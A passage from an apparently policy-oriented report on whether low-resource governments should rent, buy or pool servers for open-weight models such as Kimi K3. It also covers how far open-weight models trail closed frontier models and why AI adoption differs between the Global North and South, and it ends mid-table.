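*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) makes the same comparison over time, calculating when the total spent on local machines equals what a provider would have charged by then. Here the government pays $2.12 million up front and then saves $811,000 a year on hosted requests, after paying for electricity and staff, so it breaks even after 2.6 years.

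The saving depends heavily on K3's price, which is high for an open-weight model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not offer K3 as a cheap substitute for closed models. The officials' requests would cost $750,000 a year at the price of Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro, and the government would lose money by owning the hardware. At K2.6's price, the requests would cost $337,500. Even with K3, the bill falls to $585,000 if 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens are standing instructions billed at Moonshot's lower rate for repeated input.

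K3's reasoning could raise the bill. The model always reasons before it answers, and the vLLM developers warn that it does so at length, so the estimate of 500 output tokens per request may be too low. Another 2,000 tokens of reasoning per request would raise the hosted bill to $2.6 million. If the government used its own servers, they would have to generate five times as many tokens, so it would probably need more servers. With either option, it can limit the increase by setting K3 to a lower reasoning effort.

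### Idle servers and falling prices

The calculation so far assumes that all 10,000 officials use the system 20 times a day. If they use it less, the government would pay an outside provider less, but its own servers would cost almost as much.

| Officials using the system | Hosted bill | Cost of four servers | Own cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | $1,125,000 | $844,000 | 1.7 cents |
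| **7,500** | $844,000 | $844,000 | 2.3 cents |
| **5,000** | $563,000 | $844,000 | 3.4 cents |
| **1,000** | $113,000 | $844,000 | 16.9 cents |

Owning the hardware stops saving money when usage falls below about three quarters of what was planned. New government software rarely gets that much use in its first year, and some never does.

Buying fewer servers doesn't solve the problem. One working server and a spare cost $522,000 a year. At the speed assumed above, the working server can answer about 84,000 requests in an office day, which Moonshot would handle for $471,000 a year. Even at full load during office hours, the small installation costs more than Moonshot because its five salaries are spread over too few requests. It would also cost more than the health ministry's thousand clinics would pay for K3, which is $1,690 a day, or about $420,000 over 250 days.

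Even if fully used during office hours, the servers run for only 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. A government could use them overnight to translate archives or search old case files for little more than the electricity it already pays for. It could also rent servers for office hours only. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 an hour on November 28. At that price, renting three servers for 2,000 hours would cost $521,000. The same staff would bring the total to $721,000, still less than owning four servers.

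Rental prices vary widely. Spheron offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour in November, or $6.74 each, on "spot" terms that let the provider take the machines back. SemiAnalysis used rates of $2.26 to $3.00 in August. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in late November, so a government that can wait may get a better deal whether it buys or rents.

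The strongest financial argument against buying servers is that the price of K3's level of ability will probably fall. Over four years, the government's servers cost $3.4 million. If the hosted price of equally good answers halves every year, the same work costs $2.1 million from a provider. If the price falls fivefold every year, the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, it costs $1.4 million. Owning the servers is cheaper only if the hosted price falls by less than about 19% a year.

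The owner benefits from some of this progress because it can run a better model on the same machines, but it can't recover the money it spent on capacity it no longer needs. If a government always wants the newest flagship, the next one may be too large for its machines.

A government that buys servers should have a reason other than price, such as keeping its files in the country or keeping essential services running if a provider cuts off access. It can then buy only enough capacity for the work that needs this protection. Tax assessments and hospital records may justify two servers at $522,000 a year, while the rest of the civil service uses a hosted model.

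### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Most official work doesn't need K3. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, runs on four AMD accelerators that Featherless supplied to one customer for $7,592 a month, or about $91,000 a year. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that GLM-5.2 scores 91.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, close to K3's 93.5. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scores 46.2 against K3's 67.5. Officials who summarise letters might never notice the difference, but a team using agents to maintain government software would.

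A model of moderate size costs far less to start with, but using it to serve many people can still be expensive. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* pairs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with two A100 accelerators, which together cost $30,000 in 2025 prices. It estimates a capacity of 139 million tokens a month, equivalent to 220 tokens a second for eight hours a day over 22 days. If the estimate refers to output, one machine could serve about 630 of the officials. Serving all 10,000 would take 16 machines, for $480,000, which is not much less than the price of a single B300 server. Newer accelerators should serve more people for the same money.

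The smallest option is a desktop computer with one gaming card, which has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves room for a few conversations. K3 is too large for such a machine. Its most heavily compressed version takes up 466 gigabytes, nearly twice the combined memory of eight such cards, and Featherless considers it the least faithful copy on offer.

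The desktop costs a few thousand dollars, plugs into an ordinary wall socket and keeps working when the internet fails. A district office could use it to sort letters or copy details from forms into a database. If small local models handled 80% of the officials' requests, the hosted K3 bill would fall from $1,125,000 to $225,000. That shift would probably save more than choosing between renting and owning servers for K3, provided someone checks that the small models do the routine work well enough.

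### What a state can afford to build

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey set out what a state with little or no AI capability could realistically build. They describe their cost figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the state pays for | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| **Domestic inference** for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
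| **National models**, made by further training open-weight models on local languages and subjects | Single-digit millions of dollars per model |
| **Evaluation and talent**, meaning independent tests of models and people who can operate and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| **Control of data**, including the legal power to audit systems | Modest, and mainly legal and institutional |

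Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for inference is at least several times the $2.1 million that the four K3 servers cost. Much of the gap arises because their figure covers all of a government's sensitive work plus its power grid, hospitals and other essential services, while the four servers handle only everyday questions from 10,000 officials. Even the servers for 64 B300s, the number Moonshot recommends, would cost only about $4.2 million, excluding the network and the building. A small state could therefore start by spending well below the bottom of their range.

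Evaluation and skilled staff may be harder for the poorest states to fund, because they are a yearly expense. They should also be funded first, because a government that can't test models has no basis for choosing between K3 and a gaming card, and will probably buy whatever a vendor recommends. The full programme may cost tens of millions of dollars, but a dozen people testing models on real letters in the languages citizens write in would cost about $480,000 a year at the pay assumed above, a little less than one B300 server.

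Woodward and Rogoyski rule out training a frontier model. The computing cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend will pass $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the usual scale for such work, would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and draw 130 to 180 megawatts. By comparison, the four K3 servers draw 58 kilowatts, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. Money alone would not be enough, because new power supplies take years to build and few researchers outside the leading companies know how to train these models. A state that trained one such model would have to spend more the next year to keep up.

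Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a weaker form of the ambition is feasible. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so a determined state can always build something like last year's model. But a low-resource state seems to have little reason to build one when it can download one. The best reason is that developers might stop releasing weights. Even then, copies the state already has would keep working, and K3's files fit on a single hard drive. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights at home, along with enough hardware to run them in an emergency.

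### Sharing servers with neighbours

Small states could also pool their servers, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. They point to Europe's shared supercomputers and to a machine in India with Emirati financing and American chips.

Sharing servers could save states a lot of money. Suppose ten states each have 1,000 officials who use the model in the same way as before. Each state would pay $522,000 a year for its own working server and a spare, while Moonshot would charge it $112,500 for hosted access at K3's list price. If the ten states shared the four-server installation, each would pay about $84,000 a year, which is less than the price of hosted access. Sharing saves money because the states need only one team of engineers and one spare server instead of ten of each.

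The calculation leaves out the network connections between the countries, and it still depends on nearly everyone using the system. Neighbouring countries also tend to work the same hours. Ten West African governments would all send their requests during the same part of the day and leave the servers idle at night, whereas a global provider can fill those hours with customers elsewhere.

Control is the more serious difficulty. The servers must be in one of the ten countries, and its government could cut off the others or demand to see their requests. Members might distrust a neighbour more than a company in California, and with better reason. They would also have to agree on whose work comes first when a server fails during an election or an epidemic. Each state could lower the risk by keeping its own copy of the weights and one small server for its most sensitive files, but every such server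 would reduce the savings from pooling.

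## How far affordable models trail the frontier

A government that runs its own models must use weaker ones than the market leaders sell. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on a broad index of tests. The lag is roughly twice as long for hacking, and longer still on tests with secret questions. Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind when Epoch AI last measured them, and probably further behind in real use.

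### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a cheaper or open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot over that period. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

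For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the lag to six months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 is still behind under the strict rule but may count as level under the 5% rule.

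The average gap in those months was 8 points. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Much the same data can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months. For a government planning purchases, the longer figures are safer if overrating a model would do serious harm.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a newer measurement, taken on December 3 with an index from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days before the measurement, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that cannot or prefers not to use Chinese models is therefore about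 six months behind instead of three. But Ergo should need less memory than Kimi K3, because it has about 1.1 trillion weights, well under half as many.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind the closed frontier at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 2025 | 130 |
| **Kimi K3** (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
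| **Ergo** (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

A model's lag behind the frontier is smallest on the day it is released. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed. A ministry that installed it on the day it was released and kept it for two years would end up 26 months behind. For a state with slow procurement, how often it replaces its models may matter more than whether they are open or closed.

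Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, gives little reason to expect the lag to vanish soon. Across 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In June, Dborin extended the trend line for Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open-weight models would catch up on December 3, 2026, but did not take the forecast seriously. On that date, Raschka found them 93 days behind on a related index.

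The lag may move in cycles, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues. A leading company finds a new way to make models useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which most experts regard as the start of the era of agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catching-up time halves with each cycle, but there have been only three cycles, and the result depends on which leading model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, stayed ahead of open-weight models for six months.

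### Where the lag is longer

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a version of the Epoch index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

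The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a shorter lag in July. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, but the result suggests that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks.

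GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, costing $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

The closed models of April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI's July result does not show how long open-weight models would take to match them. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index but was still five points behind Mythos Preview.

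Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can handle. It uses data from METR, which measures task length by how long a human would need and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, concludes that both kinds are adequate for tasks under eight hours. That seems generous, since if a model fails half its eight-hour tasks, someone has to find the failures and redo the work.

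How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends more on whether a test's questions are secret than on its subject. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose makers keep the questions secret, and four to six months behind on public ones. These estimates cover eight private and nine public benchmarks, each divided into score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

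The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train on public questions or close imitations of them. Closed developers do this too, but they also have more paying customers, and they learn what their models get wrong from those customers' real work. Cloutier and colleagues, whose results depend partly on public tests, still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite. Epoch AI saw a similar pattern when it gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and that the open-weight models struggled even with those.

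The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through hosts other than the developers, and faulty settings on those hosts can lower the scores. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI, for instance, had access to problems from FrontierMath, which may have helped its models reach thresholds early. Even so, a ministry's own files are more like a private test than a public one, so the ministry should plan for a lag closer to eight months than to four.

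All of these lags are measured from the release of a closed model, but the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the wait for Claude Fable 5 was 114 days, assuming that its sibling Mythos finished training in mid-February. If Fable 5.1 had a similar wait, K3.1 Pro would be about seven months behind the models Anthropic had internally. The extra lag makes no difference to a health ministry, which cannot buy an unreleased model, but it could matter to a state whose rivals get early access.

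### Models for one gaming card

The best open-weight models need servers that many states cannot afford. In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how far behind a buyer would be with a single top gaming card, which then cost less than $2,500. It worked out the largest model that would fit:

memory used = weights + conversation data + software overhead

Stored at four bits, each weight takes up about 0.54 bytes, including scaling data. An 8,000-token conversation adds 6.6 gigabytes and the software about 2, so a 32-gigabyte card can hold a model with around 40 billion weights. Epoch AI then compared the score trends of the best small models and frontier models. The small models were 6.3 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 7.3 and 7.4 months behind on two exam-style tests, but 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers.

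The exam scores probably overstate how capable small models are. A small model can hold less knowledge and fewer skills, and its developer can prioritize the ones that popular tests measure, often through distillation. Developers cannot know what people will ask on LM Arena, which may be why the lag there is longer. Epoch AI itself warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

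The memory estimate also overstates how large a reasoning model can fit. If a model writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, its conversation data takes up about 15 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion weights.

Both small models and the frontier have improved since August 2025, but small models still seem to need supervision. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running Alibaba's Qwen models at a small software company. The company's professional graphics card, which has more memory than a gaming card, paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis could not leave the models to work alone, despite often hearing that they were nearly as good as Claude Opus. They got stuck in endless loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. A district office could tolerate these faults if a clerk read every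 draft, but an agent working through the night would be much riskier.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread widely while the leaders stay ahead. Their model concerns the cost of training. In simplified form, a developer spends an amount I on computation, and E is how much useful computation each dollar buys. E rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The model's performance P depends on the product of the two:

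P = f(I × E)

A developer needs a fixed amount of useful computation to reach a given performance, so the cost falls as a dollar buys more computation. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $12.5 million in three years, and many more developers will be able to afford it. This wider availability is called the access effect.

Each year the same budget buys more useful computation, so a developer can train a better model without spending more. This performance effect also benefits the largest spenders. By the time a small developer can match today's best model, the leader has used the same improvements to train a better one.

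The formula for how long a buyer waits for a price to fall also gives the time a small developer needs to match the leader's current model. If the small developer has a budget of $1 million, the leader has $1 billion, and useful computation per dollar grows fourfold a year, the wait is ln 1,000 / ln 4, or about five years.

A state that downloads K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the frontier, because someone else has paid for the training. The state's own wealth hardly affects this lag, which depends on the budgets of companies such as Moonshot and Amazon and their willingness to release model weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If companies stopped releasing weights, a state that could not buy hosted access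 would be left with the existing open models and fall further behind as the frontier advanced.

Both effects carry over to inference. The access effect is the falling price of a given score. The performance effect is that when tokens become ten times cheaper, a rich user can get better results by letting each agent reason for longer or by running ten times as many agents.

But a state can concentrate inference spending on a few problems more easily than training spending. A state with 1/1,000 of the leader's training budget gets a weaker model for every purpose. If a ministry with $1,000 a day for inference uses the same model as a large company with $1 million a day, the ministry can spend its whole budget on one urgent question and get as good an answer as the company would for $1,000. The company can do that for a thousand questions a day. Cheap inference therefore helps a small state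 more with its few most important problems than with high-volume work.

### Whether the gap will close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep outspending everyone else. Their "meek" models are those trained on small computing budgets. The argument starts from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to the useful computation C that went into training it:

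L = L0 + A / C^α

L0 is a floor on the loss that no amount of computation can lower. A and α are constants, and α is small, so each further cut in the loss takes a much larger increase in computation. The leader cannot get its loss below L0, so its advantage over a small developer cannot exceed the gap between the small developer's loss and L0. That gap shrinks every year as chips and algorithms improve.

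The table below shows an invented example with α = 0.15. The leader starts with 1,000 times the small developer's budget and triples its spending every year, while the small developer's budget stays the same. Useful computation per dollar quadruples every year for both. Loss here means the distance above L0, with the small developer's starting distance set to 1.

| | Now | In 5 years | In 10 years |
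|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader's budget, as a multiple of the small developer's** | 1,000 | 243,000 | 59 million |
| **Small developer's loss** | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| **Leader's loss** | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Difference** | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| **Years the small developer needs to match the leader's current model** | 5.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 |

The difference in loss falls by more than four fifths in ten years, while the lag grows from 5 years to nearly 13. The MIT argument is compatible with that of Pilz and colleagues because a follower can fall further behind in time and still get closer in ability. This is a reason not to judge a model by its lag alone.

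The MIT argument assumes that developers will keep training for the same objective. The cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe suggest otherwise, since reasoning and then agents each gave the leaders a new objective and reopened the gap. The argument also assumes that better algorithms reach small developers, but if the leaders keep their best ideas secret, efficiency will rise faster for them than for everyone else.

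The most doubtful assumption is that a small difference in loss makes little difference to a model's usefulness. If any failed step ruins a task, an agent that fails at 1% of its steps will finish about 13% of 200-step tasks, while one that fails at 0.1% will finish about 82%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but only the second would be much use to a government short of staff to check its work.

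The MIT argument would be wrong if the gap in real work stayed the same or widened as the leaders increasingly outspent other developers. The evidence so far is mixed. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open-weight and closed models was about 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. Mozilla put it at 5 points on September 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record from 169 to 174 in November. The frontier has climbed more than twice as fast on this index since reasoning models arrived. These figures are an imperfect test, though, because companies such as Moonshot have far more money than the developers the argument is about.

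Some evidence suggests that small models are catching up with the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the LM Arena ratings of models that can run on a single gaming graphics card were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. But these ratings come from users voting between two answers, and voters may have trouble telling two good answers apart. If so, the ratings would converge even if the models' ability to do long tasks did not.

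### When an older model is enough

For some uses, a model only has to reach an absolute level of quality. If a health ministry wants to translate a vaccination leaflet into Nyanja, the translation has to be correct and easy to read, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. For triage (sorting patients by urgency), the ministry can compare models' decisions with those of experienced nurses and buy the cheapest model that does well enough. In these cases, a lag behind the frontier delays the start of the service but does no further harm once a good enough model is available.

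The required level may still be high. A triage assistant that misses one emergency in fifty could be worse than having none if nurses rely on it, and a model that performs well enough in English may fail in Bemba. The ministry needs to set its standard before it looks at models, because a standard chosen afterwards tends to drop to the level of the cheapest model.

In a contest, the outcome depends on how each side's AI capability compares with the other's. When a government negotiates a mining contract, its lawyers may use K3.1 Pro while the company's lawyers use Claude Fable 5.2 and spend a hundred times as much on tokens. Each side's model is better than any it could have used a year earlier. The same problem arises in financial markets, war and the defence of computer networks.

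LM Arena's ratings give a sense of how much a small difference can matter. In August 2025, GPT-5 was rated 1,461, and the best model for a gaming card, from the Qwen family, was rated 1,382. Under the standard rating formula, the probability that voters prefer the stronger model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) = 0.61

Voters would prefer the small model's answer 39% of the time, which is good enough for many office tasks. But if two sides played 101 independent rounds at those odds, the stronger side would win most of the rounds about 99% of the time.

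In a contest, the gap that matters is the one between the opponents, which may be much smaller than the gap to the frontier. Two neighbouring states that download the same model are level with each other, however far both trail the frontier. An attacker may also succeed with an older model if the victim has been slow to patch its software. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on versions of Firefox whose users had not yet received the fixes.

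AISI regards the lag in cybersecurity capabilities as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A low-resource state benefits little from those months if it cannot access the closed models or has nobody to install the fixes.

Some uses also turn into contests over time. A tax office may find that a small model is good at spotting forged invoices, until the forgers start using a better model to write them. The office would then have to keep upgrading, even though its own task had not changed. A state with little money could use older models for leaflets and forms, and pay for frontier models only where someone is trying to defeat them.

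## Why low prices have not equalised use between countries

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a capable chatbot for free. Yet in the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Much of the difference comes from factors that cheaper models don't change, mainly access to electricity and the internet. Price probably matters more for how heavily people use AI than for whether they use it.

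### Points and ratios

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The first three rows of the table below come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last row comes from a report on Microsoft's newer figures by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
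|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First half of 2025** | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| **Second half of 2025** | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| **First quarter of 2026** | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| **Second quarter of 2026** | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio has barely changed. In early 2026, use rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 points in the South, which Microsoft describes as growth more than twice as fast in the North. Relative to where each group started, use grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and in the following quarter by about 5% in both.

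At the latest quarter's pace of 0.8 points, the South would need about four years to reach the North's current level of use. The best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed one, so capable models are becoming available much faster than their use is spreading.

The average for the South is a poor guide to low-resource states because India and China dominate it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 15.7% of working-age Indians and 16.3% of working-age Chinese used AI in the second half of 2025. The share was 12.3% in Zambia, 8.1% in Kenya and 5.1% in Cambodia, the lowest of all. Kenya's share had risen by only 0.3 percentage points in six months, so Kenya fell further behind the North in both absolute and relative terms. Cambodia's share grew by about a tenth of its earlier level, a slightly faster rate than the North's.

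### How Microsoft counts AI users

Microsoft cannot see most of the people it counts. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain that the estimate starts with diagnostic data from Windows computers, which show visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Microsoft then scales up from Windows users to the whole population:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer or tablet) × (adjustment for phones)

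Suppose 20% of a country's active Windows users visit AI sites. Multiplying by a device adjustment of 0.2 gives an estimate that 4% of working-age people use AI on computers. If the country's web traffic from phones is twice its traffic from computers, Microsoft assumes that another 8% use AI on phones. It then subtracts 0.3 points for people who probably do both, which gives 11.7%. Two thirds of this result depends on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their browsing.

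That assumption matters most in poor countries, where many people own a phone but no computer. If they mostly use AI through a messaging app, Microsoft probably undercounts them. But the device factor never falls below 0.1, however few computers a country has, which may inflate the figures for the lowest-ranked countries.

Misra and colleagues warn that their data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Where few users agree to share data, as in parts of Europe, they blend the national figure with the world average, which probably understates European use. They give countries with little traffic a regional average. Burundi, Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda, among others, have the same figure, so the table doesn't show whether Ugandans use AI more than Somalis do.

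Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's AI buildout*, reports that Microsoft Cloud brought in more than $214 billion in the year to June 2026. Microsoft recommends that governments invest in digital infrastructure and skills, and it stands to gain if they do because it sells cloud services and AI assistants. Outsiders can download the country estimates but not the diagnostic data behind them. These are reasons to compare the figures with another source's, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

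### How heavily people use AI

Anthropic scores each country's use of Claude relative to its working-age population. A score of 1 means a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the world's working-age people. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

These gaps are much larger than those Microsoft reports. Singapore's use per person was 23 times Nigeria's by Anthropic's measure, but its share of people using AI was only about 7 times the West African average that Microsoft assigns to Nigeria. One reason is that Anthropic's index reflects the volume of use, while Microsoft counts users. A programmer who works with Claude all day adds far more to Anthropic's index than a student who asks it one question. Claude is also a single product that is popular with programmers, so its users are a poor sample of AI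 users in general.

Both sources find that richer countries use more AI. Anthropic finds that countries with 1% higher GDP per person use Claude 0.7% more on average, so a country ten times richer would use it about five times as much. Misra and colleagues find a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by GDP per person and by AI use, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

Income still leaves a lot unexplained. In early 2025, Jordan, with a GDP per person of about $4,500, had an AI user share of 25.4%, almost the same as the United States at 26.3%. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes Anthropic's claim, repeated in 2026, that GDP per person explains uneven adoption well. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) finds that, among the more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some used three times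 as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others, a difference that income alone does not explain. The range across all countries is probably wider, since this comparison leaves out those with lower use.

In Anthropic's data, Claude use became noticeably more equal across American states but stayed as uneven as before between countries. Anthropic estimated that use per person could be the same throughout the United States in two to five years if the trend among the states continued. Claude costs the same in Utah as in Lagos, but the states also share a language, a payment system and near-universal electricity.

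### DeepSeek and the absence of American services

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's market share varied widely between countries in the second half of 2025, even though DeepSeek looks like the best case for the power of low prices. The Chinese company had released a strong open-weight model and a free chatbot with no paid tier in January 2025. The last column below assumes that market share means the share of a country's AI users.

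| Country | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people using any AI | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| **Belarus** | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| **Cuba** | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| **Russia** | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |

For Africa, Microsoft estimates only that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher than in other regions.

Price can't explain this pattern by itself, since DeepSeek is also free in Canada, where few people use it. In each of the four countries in the table, either American companies restrict their services or the government does, so people have fewer chatbots to choose from. DeepSeek's share is minimal in Israel and South Korea, where users already had services they liked.

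Africa is a better test of the effect of price, because the main American chatbots are available in most of the continent. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity there partly to its being free, whereas Western services require a credit card or paid upgrade for full use. But Microsoft also describes promotion by Huawei and other Chinese firms, including deals with telephone companies. ChatGPT has a free version too, so DeepSeek's price advantage applies mainly to people who reach that version's limits.

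Some of DeepSeek's users may have the app only because it came installed on their phones. Microsoft gives no figures for preinstallation, and its Windows data would be a poor source for them. Comparing buyers of similar phones in the same city, some with DeepSeek already installed and some without, would best separate this effect from that of price. A telephone company could isolate the effect of price by dropping the data charge for DeepSeek in some districts before others.

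In Belarus, access to a free chatbot did not make up for the lack of American services. The country had a GDP per person of about $7,800 and 94% of its people were online, but only 7.6% of working-age people used AI in early 2025. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is slightly richer and less connected, the figure was 18.2%. The missing American services may not explain this difference, because Microsoft's estimate for Armenia is 6.2%, even though ChatGPT is available there and income is similar to that of Belarus.

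China shows how fast use can grow after a good model appears. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of Chinese people using AI rose from 8% to 20% in the months after DeepSeek's release, while the American share stayed at about 25%. Several Chinese chatbots were already free, so DeepSeek must have attracted people by its quality or fame. Microsoft's later table lists China at only 16.3% for the second half of 2025. Either some of the new users stopped using AI or the two figures are averages over different months.

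### Is price the main barrier?

The price of a given AI capability has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the ratio of use between North and South hasn't changed. This suggests that price isn't the main barrier, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Ordinary users were already paying nothing, so lower prices couldn't save them money. And the South might have fallen further behind without the better free models that cheap inference made possible.

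A more direct approach is to find where people drop out on the way to using AI. Microsoft publishes the share of people in each bloc who have electricity, use the internet and have basic digital skills. If each group is part of the one before, dividing each share by the previous one gives the share of people who get past each step.

| Step | Global North | Global South | North's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
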